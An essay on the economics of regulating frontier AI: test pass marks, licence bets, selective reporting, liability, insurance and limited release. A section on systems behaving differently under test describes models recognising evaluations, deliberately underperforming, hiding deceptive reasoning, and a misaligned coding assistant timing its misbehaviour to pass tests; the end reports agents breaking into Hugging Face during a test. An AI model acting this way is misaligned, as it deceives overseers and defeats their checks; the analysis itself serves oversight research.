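If the test costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, α, the chance that an unsafe system passes, has to be below 5 percent for the developer of an unsafe system to expect a loss. At 4 percent, that developer loses $10 million on average per attempt. The developer of a safe system that passes 80 percent of the time gains $750 million on average after paying for the test, and so will still take it.

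The condition stays the same if developers can retake the test, as long as every attempt costs the full $50 million. At a pass rate of 4 percent, an unsafe system needs 25 attempts on average, which would cost $1.25 billion, more than the $1 billion the approval is worth.

As approval becomes more valuable, the test has to become stricter.

| Value of approval | Unsafe systems must pass less often than | Average profit from an unsafe system if α stays at 5% | Data needed, compared with the first row |
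|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | $0 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | $450 million | 1.9 times |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | $4.95 billion | 2.8 times |

The last column assumes that the result is an average of many independent measurements and that 80 percent of sound systems must still pass. A hundredfold rise in the value of approval then requires less than three times as much data. This overestimates the data needed, because a larger test also costs more, which raises *c*. But more data only reduces errors due to chance and does not reveal faults that the test isn't designed to detect.

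*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* shows how much depends on *R*, the value of approval, using the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million. Ineffective drugs pass 5 percent of the time, and effective ones pass 80 percent of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, companies with ineffective drugs stay away, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, they all apply. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of the drugs approved after the same trial would be ineffective.

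The paper also compares three simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. If a company has to show a benefit in two separate trials, a drug that does nothing has a 0.0625 percent chance of approval, so applying with one is unprofitable unless approval is worth more than about $80 billion. With a single, stricter trial, this break-even value falls to $10 billion. If success in either of two trials is enough, it falls to about $1 billion, which is at the low end of what approval is worth for a typical drug. The FDA has occasionally approved drugs on evidence this weak, such as Aduhelm in 2021, after one trial succeeded and another did not. These break-even values are rough, because the FDA relies on judgement as well as formulas, and estimates of the cost of the final trials range from about $20 million to $300 million.

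### Choosing the pass mark

Statisticians have long criticised the usual 5 percent limit on false positives as arbitrary. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, Tetenov (2014) points out that a regulator who only wanted to choose the better option would approve whichever did better in the data, so a product no better than the existing one would pass half the time. Aversion to mistaken approvals does not easily explain the 5 percent limit either. In one standard model, the regulator would have to weigh harm from a bad approval 102 times as heavily as an equal benefit lost through refusal to justify a 5 percent limit. Weighing the harm three times as heavily would justify a limit of 34 percent.

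Tetenov (2016) explains in *An economic theory of statistical testing* that a strict test changes who applies. Anyone could come up with thousands of worthless ideas for school reform, and if testing them were cheap and the standard lenient, some would pass by luck. Keeping α below *c*/*R* protects the regulator even if nearly every potential applicant has a bad proposal. Tetenov puts this ratio at around 15 percent for an average late-stage drug trial. The conventional limit on α may therefore be stricter than necessary to deter bad applications for an average drug, but too lax for a very profitable one.

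A test that deters developers with unsound systems could also help in frontier AI, where the supply of applicants is limited. In the earlier pool of 90 sound submissions and 10 unsound ones, approving everything yields 60. If a test keeps all 10 unsound submissions away and 80 percent of the sound ones pass, the total is 72, not counting the cost of the tests. The test does better than approving everything as long as more than two thirds of sound systems pass. With 70 sound submissions and 30 unsound ones, the same test yields 56, compared with zero from refusing everything.

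This works only if the regulator commits to following the test result. If the test has deterred every unsound submission, the developers who fail it have sound submissions and were unlucky, so the regulator would gain by approving them anyway. But if developers expected that, those with unsafe systems would start applying again. In the pool with 90 sound submissions, the regulator therefore has to refuse 18 systems that it has good reason to think are sound.

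The test also cannot deter a developer that is honestly mistaken about its system's safety. A developer that thinks its system has an even chance of being safe expects to pass 42 percent of the time (half of the 80 percent pass rate for safe systems plus half of the 4 percent rate for unsafe ones), so it will pay to take the test. If the system is unsafe, the regulator has to rely on the test to detect the problem, which it does 96 percent of the time.

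### Licences as bets

A regulator can also let a company earn more if its evidence is stronger. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, a company chooses from a menu of licences, each of which caps its profits at a set amount for each possible trial result. The regulator allows any licence that would earn a company with an ineffective product no more, on average, than the trial costs, so such a company can't expect to profit from running the trial. The cap for the actual result, divided by the cost of the trial, is what statisticians call an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is ineffective.

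A company that only wants the highest average profit would choose an all-or-nothing licence, which pays *R* if the evidence is strong enough and nothing otherwise. An ineffective product then passes with probability exactly *c*/*R*, so the company ends up choosing Tetenov's test. Companies that dislike risk are even less likely to pay to test an ineffective product, but some with effective products may also decide not to take the test.

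*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* adapts this scheme to a regulator who can see an AI system's outputs but not how the system works. Suppose a rule requires a system to refuse more than 90 percent of a certain class of harmful requests. The developer pays a $50 million fee for a licence to earn up to $50 million. The regulator then sends the system a random sample of such requests. Every refusal raises the earnings cap by 5 percent, and every failure to refuse lowers it by 45 percent. The cap cannot exceed $1 billion.

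If the system refuses 90 percent of requests, the gains and losses cancel on average, because 0.9 × 5 = 0.1 × 45. If it refuses fewer, the cap shrinks on average, so a developer who knows its system falls short can't expect to recover the fee. A system that refuses 97 requests out of 100 ends with a cap of about $945 million. In general, a test result *h* multiplies the cap by 1 + λ(*h* − τ), where τ is the required average and λ is the size of the bet the developer chooses. In the example, *h* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a failure, τ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. The regulator doesn't have to guess how good the system is, because a developer with a better system will choose to bet more.

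**When the scheme can work.** The aim is for every non-compliant developer to stay out and every compliant one to take part. The paper proves that some menu of licences achieves this if and only if the set of non-compliant systems, described by the results they tend to produce, is convex and closed. *Convex* means that if a developer switches at random between two non-compliant systems, the combination is also non-compliant. *Closed* means, roughly, that a system exactly on the boundary between compliant and non-compliant counts as non-compliant.

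Convexity matters because a menu that keeps out systems A and B must also keep out every random mixture of them. A licence's value for a mixture is the average of its values for the systems in it, so if the licence is worth no more than its fee for both A and B, it is worth no more than its fee for any mixture of the two.

Rules about the worst-served group often violate this condition. Suppose a medical AI system must be more than 75 percent accurate for each of two groups of patients. System A is 95 percent accurate for the first group and 65 percent for the second, and system B is the reverse. Both fail, but a developer who sends each patient to A or B at random meets the requirement, with 80 percent accuracy for each group. The regulator cannot pay this developer enough to take part without also making it profitable to offer A or B alone. The regulator would also have to turn away a developer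 with a single system that is 80 percent accurate for everyone, because its test results would look the same as those of the random mix.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* describes such mixing as a way around the rules, since it improves neither system. That seems too harsh in this example, because both groups do get 80 percent accuracy on average. The harm to the developer with the single system is a stronger objection to mixing.

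Checklists have the same problem. A model that must pass separate tests for cyber attacks and biological weapons is non-compliant if it fails either one, and the combined set of failures is usually not convex even if the set for each test is. Many rules for frontier AI would take this form. A regulator can exclude all the mixtures and accept that some compliant developers will leave, or it can set the requirement on a weighted average of the results, which always satisfies the convexity condition. But an average lets strong performance in one area make up for weak performance in another, which a rule about the worst result is meant to prevent.

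In a simulation with three forbidden patterns of results, a regulator who tested against each pattern separately licensed a developer who mixed all three equally, but a regulator who tested against every possible mixture did not.

The paper also reports a test of two systems trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, where 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training images appeared against water. The standard system often relied on the background. The second system, trained to do well on the group of images it handled worst, relied on the background less. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, the second system's licence reached the maximum, while the standard system never earned back its fee. Most of the difference came from hard cases such as waterbirds on land. However, the regulator had built its list of forbidden behaviour from the standard system, so the experiment did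 not show whether the method would catch a fault nobody had identified beforehand.

In one simulation of a fairness rule, the regulator allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Developers took part only once their gap had fallen to 0.45, because the test statistic overstated the gap. The scheme therefore kept out developers who complied with the rule but had gaps between 0.45 and 0.6.

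No AI law now in force lets officials cap a developer's revenue based on its test results. The scheme also requires the regulator to sample the situations that matter, but real attacks are not a random sample.

### When companies report only their successes

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows what a test costs each developer. Malladi studies a regulator who knows neither this cost nor what approval is worth to the developer, and who sees only the results the developer chooses to report. In this setting, the developer can hide failures or make them up, but it cannot make up a success.

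The regulator then learns nothing from reported failures, and a report of 100 successes shows only that the company was willing to pay for them. If each trial costs *k* and succeeds with probability *q*, a success costs *k*/*q* on average. For example, suppose approval is worth $15 million to each of three companies.

| Company | Success rate | Cost per trial | Average cost of 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
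| A | 90% | $90,000 | $10 million |
| B | 30% | $30,000 | $10 million |
| C | 90% | $270,000 | $30 million |

If the regulator requires 100 successes, A runs about 111 trials and B runs about 333, hiding its failures. Both submit the same report and gain approval. C's product is as good as A's, but C does not apply because its trials are too expensive. Malladi proves that companies with the same ratio of cost to benefit always have the same preferences among the regulator's options, so no rule based on reported successes can separate A from B. If the regulator raised the standard to 200 successes, neither would apply.

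The results in Tetenov's papers are more favourable because the regulator knows the cost and value of each attempt. Hidden failures then matter much less, since a company pays for them whether or not it reports them. In Malladi's model, the regulator cannot tell whether a company has many successes because its product is good or because testing is cheap, so it often grants only partial approval.

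Drug regulation offers some indirect support for the model. Malladi cites a 1997 study that found that the length of FDA reviews was related to the ratio of a company's research costs to its drug sales, but not significantly to research costs alone. Other explanations are possible, since companies that spend heavily on research may also submit different kinds of evidence.

The direct remedy is to make companies register every trial before it starts. Officials would then see that A had succeeded in 100 of 111 trials and B in 100 of 333. Even so, a company could choose favourable test conditions or stop as soon as the results looked good. Registration would be harder to enforce for AI, because a developer can run thousands of tests on its own computers without outsiders noticing.

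### When the developer designs the test

Even a developer that reports every result honestly can gain a lot by choosing the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard model of this problem. Suppose half of all systems are sound, and the regulator approves a system only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be sound. The developer does not yet know whether its system is sound. It can choose any test but must report the result.

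A perfect test would lead to approval half the time. The developer does better with a test that every sound system and a third of unsound systems pass. Out of 100 systems, 50 sound ones and about 17 unsound ones would pass. A system that passes is exactly 75 percent likely to be sound, which meets the regulator's threshold for approval. The developer therefore gets approval two thirds of the time, which is the share of sound systems divided by the threshold (0.5/0.75).

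This test leaves the regulator no better off than refusing every system. The regulator gains 1 from each sound system it approves and loses 3 from each unsound one. Approving the 50 sound systems gains it 50, but the losses from the unsound ones cancel that gain. With a perfect test, it would have gained 50.

Developers could design a test that unsafe systems might pass without committing fraud. They could give testers a week when serious attackers would take months, or leave out the kind of misuse that worries them most. If an unsafe system passes a third of the time, the test deters developers who know their system is unsafe only if it costs more than a third of what approval is worth. For an approval worth $1 billion, that is more than $333 million.

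A regulator can improve the result by committing to a stricter standard than it would otherwise want. If it approves only systems that are at least 95 percent likely to be sound, the developer has to choose a test that, out of 100 systems, passes the 50 sound ones and fewer than three unsound ones. The regulator's total then rises from zero to about 42. But this requires officials to know how often unsound systems pass the test. A developer that knows its system is sound also has a reason to pick a harder test that an unsound system would fail, so the choice of an easy test may be a warning sign.

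### What AI can borrow from drug approval

Drug regulators already require companies to run expensive tests, then use the results to decide whether a product may go ahead. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this *approval regulation*. Because regulators can refuse approval, they can set the rules for testing, and companies run more tests than they otherwise would. Drug companies also tend to earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want to keep the regulator's trust for future applications. Frontier AI developers have a similar reason to behave well.

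But drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can combine evidence from thousands of patients who took it. Developers and customers can keep changing an AI model after testing, and it is often unclear when these changes make it a new product. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. AI may cause some harms that nobody has thought of. Regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis similarly failed to consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

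Outsiders can usually tell that a drug trial is under way because clinics, funders and government agencies are involved, but AI testing mostly happens inside the developer. An unapproved drug on a shelf also does little harm, whereas thieves could steal and use an unreleased AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should have to approve some large training runs before they begin. They do not claim that approval regulation is impossible for AI, and they note that computing providers could help officials detect such runs.

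*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes a process based on aircraft certification. A regulator would authorise the training of very large models, then agree with the developer on a list of requirements and on experiments to show that the model meets each one. The report argues that this is practical because few companies can afford to build such models. As evidence for the aviation system, it notes that only two people had died on American commercial flights since 2010. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad in an aircraft that the same system had certified. The report lists designing reliable experiments as one of the main obstacles.

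The system works less well after approval, even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI regulator would probably depend more on follow-up, because models and the ways people use them change faster.

The cost-and-error condition suggests that the easiest parts of drug approval to borrow are setting the pass mark in advance, requiring developers to register every attempt, and having someone other than the developer choose the test. But an AI regulator could not know α as a drug regulator does. In a well-run drug trial, an ineffective drug passes mainly by chance, and statisticians can calculate how often that happens, but an unsafe AI model may pass because the test missed its fault, and nobody knows how often that happens.

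### Systems that behave differently under test

A test is useful only if the system behaves much the same during the test as it does afterwards. Volkswagen cheated emissions tests with software that recognised them and temporarily reduced the car's pollution. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI systems could also behave differently during tests, without anyone programming them to. A system might follow the rules only when it detects a test, or deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It would only have to act as if it were planning around the test, and would not need to be conscious.

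Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI coding assistant with an even chance of being *misaligned*, meaning that it has goals its developer did not intend. Suppose a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1 percent of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests without doing so, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests, it will pass all 1,000, and the odds remain even. In terms of the earlier condition, α is then 1, so a developer with a misaligned assistant would still gain by taking any test that costs less than approval is worth. The developer may also be as unaware of the problem as the regulator, whereas Volkswagen knew what its software did.

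Evidence for this concern was still limited in 2025. Kovařík and colleagues report cases of AI models recognising that they were being tested. They also describe a model whose developer penalised signs of deceptive reasoning. The model learned to hide those signs but continued the behaviour. Their examples of deception came from simulated settings, and they knew of no such test failure that had caused significant harm.

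One reply is to design tests that the system cannot tell apart from real use. A misaligned system would then have to risk failing the test to misbehave later. Suppose the coding assistant faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks, and misbehaves at the same rate in both. It would do the most damage on average by misbehaving about once every 1,000 tasks. At that rate, it would have a 37 percent chance of passing the tests, and if it passed, it would write insecure code in about ten real tasks. Ten failures may be tolerable if the flaws are minor, but not if a single act could cause a disaster.

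Tests are also hard to keep realistic. Antivirus companies set up fake targets to attract malware, and malware writers respond by programming their software to detect these targets. The most dangerous actions are the hardest to test realistically, because testers cannot, for example, give a system real control of a power grid to see what it does.

Another reply is to use evidence that depends less on how the system behaves in a test. Researchers can study a model's internal workings for signs that it treats tests differently from real use, and developers can monitor it after release. Carpenter and Ezell expect these methods to complement behavioural tests, though in 2024 researchers were still asking whether studying internal workings could reveal much about the largest models. Monitoring can reveal behaviour that appears only in real use, but people are already using the system by then.

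## Taxes, liability and limited release

A regulator can influence a developer's decisions before release by making the developer pay for any harm, even if the fault appears only afterward. A developer that expects its system to cause harm will give up more for protection from penalties than one that does not, just as careless drivers will pay more for an insurance policy without a deductible.

### A choice between two tracks

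Suppose a regulator offers two tracks. On the light track, a developer spends $10 million on paperwork and pays a $2 billion penalty if its system causes serious harm. On the strict track, it spends $110 million on testing, monitoring and a slower release, but pays no penalty if something goes wrong. A developer who puts the chance of serious harm at *q* expects to pay 10 + 2,000*q* (in millions of dollars) on the light track, so it chooses that track when

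*q* < (110 − 10)/2,000 = 5 percent.

| Chance of serious harm | Expected cost, light track | Cost, strict track | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30 million | $110 million | Light |
| 10% | $210 million | $110 million | Strict |

The strict requirements then apply only where they are worth their cost. If they prevent four fifths of serious harms, and each harm costs society $2 billion, they save $160 million on average for the system with a 10 percent chance of serious harm but only $16 million for the one with a 1 percent chance. They cost an extra $100 million in both cases.

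This sorting fails if the developer does not expect to pay the full penalty. If the developer of the 10 percent system has only $500 million to lose, it expects to pay $60 million on the light track and will choose it. The same happens if courts can trace only a quarter of harms to the developer responsible. The regulator could make up for untraced harms by raising the penalty to $8 billion, but that won't work on a developer that could not pay even $2 billion. The menu also sorts developers by what they believe about their systems, so one that wrongly puts a 10 percent risk at 1 percent will choose the light track.

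The Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed a menu of regulatory tracks for AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, which The Wall Street Journal published on 20 March 2026. He starts from the problem that companies know more about their systems than regulators do. In one version of such a menu, developers can open their systems to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, or keep them private and accept full liability for harm. Safe developers then choose inspection and unsafe ones choose liability, which is the reverse of the sorting in the first example.

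Suppose the audit costs $10 million, a bad finding costs the developer another $1 billion, and the penalty for harm under the liability track is again $2 billion. The developer of the 10 percent system expects to pay $200 million under liability, so it avoids the audit if the chance of a bad finding is above 19 percent. The developer of the 1 percent system expects to pay $20 million under liability, so it accepts the audit only if the chance of a false alarm is below 1 percent. A mediocre auditor can therefore deter unsafe developers, but it will also deter safe ones unless its false alarms are very rare. If no method exists for testing the developers' claims and the auditor never finds anything, both developers choose the audit and get the lighter rules.

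### Making developers pay for harm

American courts already make some developers pay for harm, but usually only if the developer was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an article in Noema magazine, Gabriel Weil explains that a plaintiff generally has to prove the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care.

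The difference between negligence and strict liability matters most for new safeguards. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on a safeguard that would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but no other company uses it yet. A court might not call the developer careless for leaving it out, so ordinary negligence law gives the developer little reason to pay for it. Under strict liability, the developer would owe damages for the harm even if it had not been careless, so it could expect to save money by adopting the safeguard.

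The legal think tank LawAI says another advantage of liability is that nobody has to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. Two officials who disagree about the harm from a false approval may never settle on an approval threshold, but a court can order a developer to pay for an injury that has already happened. If AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected, developers will automatically pay more. Liability also gives them a reason to use expertise that the government doesn't have.

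Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of negligence law, arguing that it takes better account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. Suppose a model earns its developer $100 million, gives the public another $200 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for, and is expected to cause $150 million of harm. Releasing it produces a net benefit of $150 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $50 million and keep the model off the market. Under negligence law, the developer could release the model without paying for the harm, as long as it took reasonable care. But a court would then have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that regulators themselves struggle to assess.

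Fryer reports that legal risk has already had this kind of effect. He says companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that chose candidates more fairly than people did, because the legal risk was not worth it. He gives no figures, and it is hard to know how common this is.

Developers and their critics also disagree about who should pay when a customer misuses a model. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *Where We Are Headed Part II* that a developer should pay if a model escapes during an internal test and starts scamming people. But he thinks it unreasonable to hold a developer liable for everything its customers do across nearly every industry, because no company could carry that much risk.

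Even strict liability does little to deter companies from risking harms that would cost far more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1 percent risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so it expects to pay only $500 million. It would gain from taking the risk if the profit were more than $500 million.

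### Insurance and bonds

Requiring developers to buy liability insurance is one way to make sure that money is available. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for this as an alternative to safety auditors whom developers choose and pay. An insurer risks its own capital on its assessment of a developer, so it has a strong reason to get the assessment right.

Suppose an insurer sells a developer $5 billion of cover. If the chance of a full claim is 1 percent a year, the insurer breaks even at an annual premium of $50 million. If the true chance is 4 percent, the insurer loses an average of $150 million a year at that premium. An insurer that can tell the two risks apart will charge the riskier developer $200 million and the safer one $50 million, which rewards the safer developer for its safety work.

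Insurance can also help with moral hazard. LawAI notes that an insurer profits from any reduction in risk after it sells a policy. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how customers drive. An AI insurer would have a similar reason to watch what a developer does after release, when a regulator may have stopped paying attention.

But an insurer has to find out how risky a developer is, and may have no better way to do that than the regulator has. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Washington think tank CSIS finds that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how customers manage those models, or whether they have the controls they claim. Insurers therefore cannot price adverse selection or moral hazard. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says the market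 never developed a way to verify customers' precautions.

Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Mosaic, another insurer, called the technology too much of a "black box".

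If an insurer cannot tell the 1 percent developer from the 4 percent one, and expects equal numbers of each, it has to charge both at least $125 million. Safe developers then pay $75 million more than their cover is worth, and many of them will leave if insurance is voluntary. Making insurance compulsory keeps them in the market, but they still get no reward for being safe.

An insurer's potential losses are also limited. It has to hold capital against large and unpredictable claims, and LawAI notes that this restricts how much risk it can take on. In the example, the insurer would lose $5 billion whether a disaster cost $5 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has much more reason to prevent moderate accidents than to distinguish a very large disaster from a catastrophic one.

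Investors could take on some of the risk that insurers cannot. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. On a $1 billion bond, investors who put the chance of disaster at 2 percent a year would want an extra $20 million a year to break even, and more for bearing the risk. The article suggests that regulators could require such cover.

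The money from a catastrophe bond is available even if the developer goes bankrupt, but investors bear the loss. The developer has a reason to be careful only if investors can recognise careful developers and accept a lower return from them. A regulator could instead require developers to deposit their own money, which they would get back after some years without serious harm. The deposit would preserve developers' incentive to be careful, but tie up money they could have spent on research or safety.

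### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

The effect of penalties and insurance on a developer's decisions depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk, and developers may sincerely be more optimistic than regulators. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study what a regulator should do when it cannot observe this optimism.

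In the model, a developer can sell an AI system in two periods. The system benefits its users but harms other people, and the harm grows in proportion to the number of users. Releasing it to a limited group in the first period may reveal how harmful it is. The developer and the regulator both see the result before deciding what to do in the second period.

Suppose a system has 100 million potential users, and each would gain $100 per period from it and pay the developer that amount. The regulator sees an 80 percent chance that each user causes $50 of harm to others and a 20 percent chance that each causes $1,300. The expected harm is therefore $300 per user, so releasing the system to everyone immediately would lose $20 billion on average. But refusing it outright would give up an 80 percent chance of a $5 billion gain in the second period.

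A trial can achieve some of this gain. Suppose 20 million users are enough to reveal the harm for certain, and a smaller number *m* reveals it with probability √(*m*/20 million). If the trial reveals nothing, the regulator has to refuse further release.

| Users in the trial | Expected loss during the trial | Chance of learning the harm | Expected gain afterwards | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
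| 1 million | $0.2 billion | 22% | $0.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 5 million | $1.0 billion | 50% | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 10 million | $2.0 billion | 71% | $2.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 20 million | $4.0 billion | 100% | $4.0 billion | $0 |

The best trial has 5 million users. In general, if κ users are enough to learn the harm for certain and a smaller trial succeeds with probability (*m*/κ)^α, the best size is

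*m* = κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ,

where *N* is the number of potential users. Λ is the expected later gain per potential user if the trial reveals the harm, divided by the expected loss per trial user. In the example, α is 1/2 and Λ is 40/200, or 0.2.

Without regulation, a developer who suffers none of the harm would release the system to all 100 million people at once. The usual remedy in economics is a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the developer had to pay for the actual harm and shared the regulator's estimate, it would choose the trial with 5 million users out of self-interest.

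**A tax on actual harm.** Suppose the developer thinks there is only a 2 percent chance of the more harmful outcome. It expects to pay $75 per user in tax and earn $100, so it releases the system to everyone. Quadrupling the tax would raise its expected payment to $300. But the developer would then owe $200 per user even in the less harmful outcome, so it would never sell the system, however well a trial went.

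**A tax on expected harm.** The regulator could instead charge $300 per user up front, based on its own estimate of the harm, and revise the tax after the trial. This would stop the developer from releasing the system to everyone. But the developer would still run too large a trial, with about 7.5 million users, because it is almost certain that the results will be good enough to let it sell the system widely.

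To correct this, the regulator would have to add a charge that rises with the developer's optimism. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single rate would have to suit the average developer, so it would be too high for some and too low for others.

### A trial followed by release or withdrawal

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator solves this problem by limiting the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and otherwise allows only a trial of the best size. In the second, it uses the results to decide between release and withdrawal. In the example, the regulator limits the trial to 5 million users, then approves full release only if the trial shows that the harm is $50 per user.

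This achieves the best result even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. The model assumes developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator, so they all want a trial of at least 5 million users and use the full allowance. A developer more pessimistic than the regulator might choose a smaller trial.

A limit on users also works when a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the developer shares the regulator's estimate but can never owe more than its revenue of $100 per user. Because it then expects to pay only $60 per user for the harm, it releases the system to everyone. The limit prevents this because it does not depend on the developer's ability to pay later.

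A tax that took all of a developer's revenue if the developer exceeded 5 million users would have the same effect as the limit. The paper's case against taxes therefore applies only to taxes with a constant rate per user. The results also depend on the details of the model. An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough to reach the social optimum. When testing was cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability came close, even if developers could not pay for all the harm.

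The later paper also defines the best result by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right that the more harmful outcome has only a 2 percent chance, immediate release would be worth $2.5 billion in the first period alone, and most of that would be lost by running the trial. The two-stage rule therefore gives regulators the result they want even when they are too cautious. Regulators also have to be able to interpret the trial, which may be difficult if they could not assess the original submission.

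Guerreiro and colleagues think liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two otherwise mostly agree. The case for trials is stronger when neither side knows the risks and they disagree about what to expect. A trial produces information the developer doesn't have, whereas a menu of tracks can only reveal what the developer believes.

Financial regulators already run supervised trials called *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies test new products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. The EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, as a recent example in AI. Anthropic chose this limit itself, which shows that a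 developer may want a limited release, but not that it would choose the size a regulator would prefer.

### Free experimentation up to a limit

A regulator can choose the best trial size only if it knows how much a trial is likely to reveal. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator that doesn't know this. In the model, a developer advances a technology step by step and privately learns whether it is beneficial or harmful. The steps could be increases in the number of users or in the computing power used for training, so the regulator can set limits both before and after release.

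The regulator knows the initial odds that the technology is beneficial and what each side stands to gain or lose, but not what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Nobody can undo a step the developer has taken. The regulator looks for the rule that guarantees the best average result, however the developer learns.

Under the best rule, the developer pays a fixed entry fee and can then take steps up to a hard limit at no further charge. Suppose the technology has an 80 percent chance of being beneficial. If it is beneficial, the developer and the public each gain 1 per step. If it is harmful, the developer loses 1 per step, and the public loses *l* + 0.3*l*² over *l* steps, or 40 over ten steps.

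With *l* steps, the developer expects to gain 0.6*l* and the public expects to gain 0.6*l* − 0.06*l*². Their sum, 1.2*l* − 0.06*l*², is highest at 10 steps, so the regulator sets the limit there. It charges a fee of 6, which is what the developer expects to gain. The public breaks even on the technology itself and keeps the fee, so the regulator's guarantee is 6. If the regulator cared very little about revenue, it would set the limit at about 5 steps.

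No rule can guarantee the public more than 6, because the developer might learn nothing. In that case, the two sides' combined gain can't exceed 6, and the developer won't pay more than it expects to gain. If the developer learns something, the public will be no worse off. Bad news may lead the developer to stop early, which the public would also want because it has more to lose. Without enough bad news, the developer continues to the limit, as it would have anyway.

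A charge for each step could make the developer stop when the public would benefit from further work. Removing the limit would be worse. The developer wants to continue as long as it thinks the technology is more than 50 percent likely to be beneficial, but after 10 steps, the public benefits from another step only if the chance is above 87.5 percent. A developer who is 60 percent confident would therefore continue when the public would want it to stop. If that developer learned nothing and continued to 100 steps, the public would lose 540 on average.

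Koh and Sanguanmoo call this problem *weak optimism*. It is most dangerous when the main risk is a sudden disaster, because each step that passes without one makes the developer slightly more confident, perhaps just enough to take the next step. The limit also stops developers who have good reason to be 95 percent confident. But the regulator cannot make an exception for them, because a developer who is only 60 percent confident would claim to be 95 percent confident too.

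If the regulator also learns as the technology develops, it should adjust the limit. Suppose it raises its estimate of the probability that the technology is beneficial from 80 to 90 percent and expects to learn nothing more. The limit then rises from 10 steps to about 27. If the estimate falls to 70 percent instead, the limit drops to about 4 steps. A developer that has already taken 8 steps would have to stop, although it could not undo them.

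The regulator should change the limit only when its own beliefs change, not because the developer has become more confident. A regulator with its own source of evidence can therefore allow much more development when that evidence is good. A regulator that learns nothing has to keep the original limit, even if this blocks useful work.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a fixed fee and a hard limit are still best when the regulator is unsure what the developer stands to gain, though the fee and limit may change. But this rule guards against the worst way a developer could learn, so a regulator that has a good idea of how developers learn might do better with another rule. The regulator must also be able to measure the steps. It may be able to count users or estimate computing power, but a developer can make a system more dangerous without increasing either, for example by giving it new tools.

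### What a limited release can miss

A small trial may not reveal a rare fault. Suppose an AI system causes serious harm once in every 10 million uses. If 100,000 people each use it 10 times, there is about a 90 percent chance that no such harm occurs. If 100 million people then use it 10 times each, the expected number of such harms is about 100. Other harms may occur only when many people use a system. A chatbot that misleads voters is unlikely to change an election if only a few thousand people use it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes the results of a small trial easier to apply to a full release.

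A limited release also helps less if the developer cannot withdraw the system. In the two-stage model, a regulator who knows that release is irreversible should approve the system only if the expected benefit at least equals the expected harm. In the earlier example, the regulator would refuse even a trial, despite the 80 percent chance that the system is beneficial. Developers cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights, because other people can keep copies. If they keep the model on their own servers, they can cut off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but they cannot undo harm that users have already caused.

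Harm can also happen before any release, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing the cyber abilities of an internal-only research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

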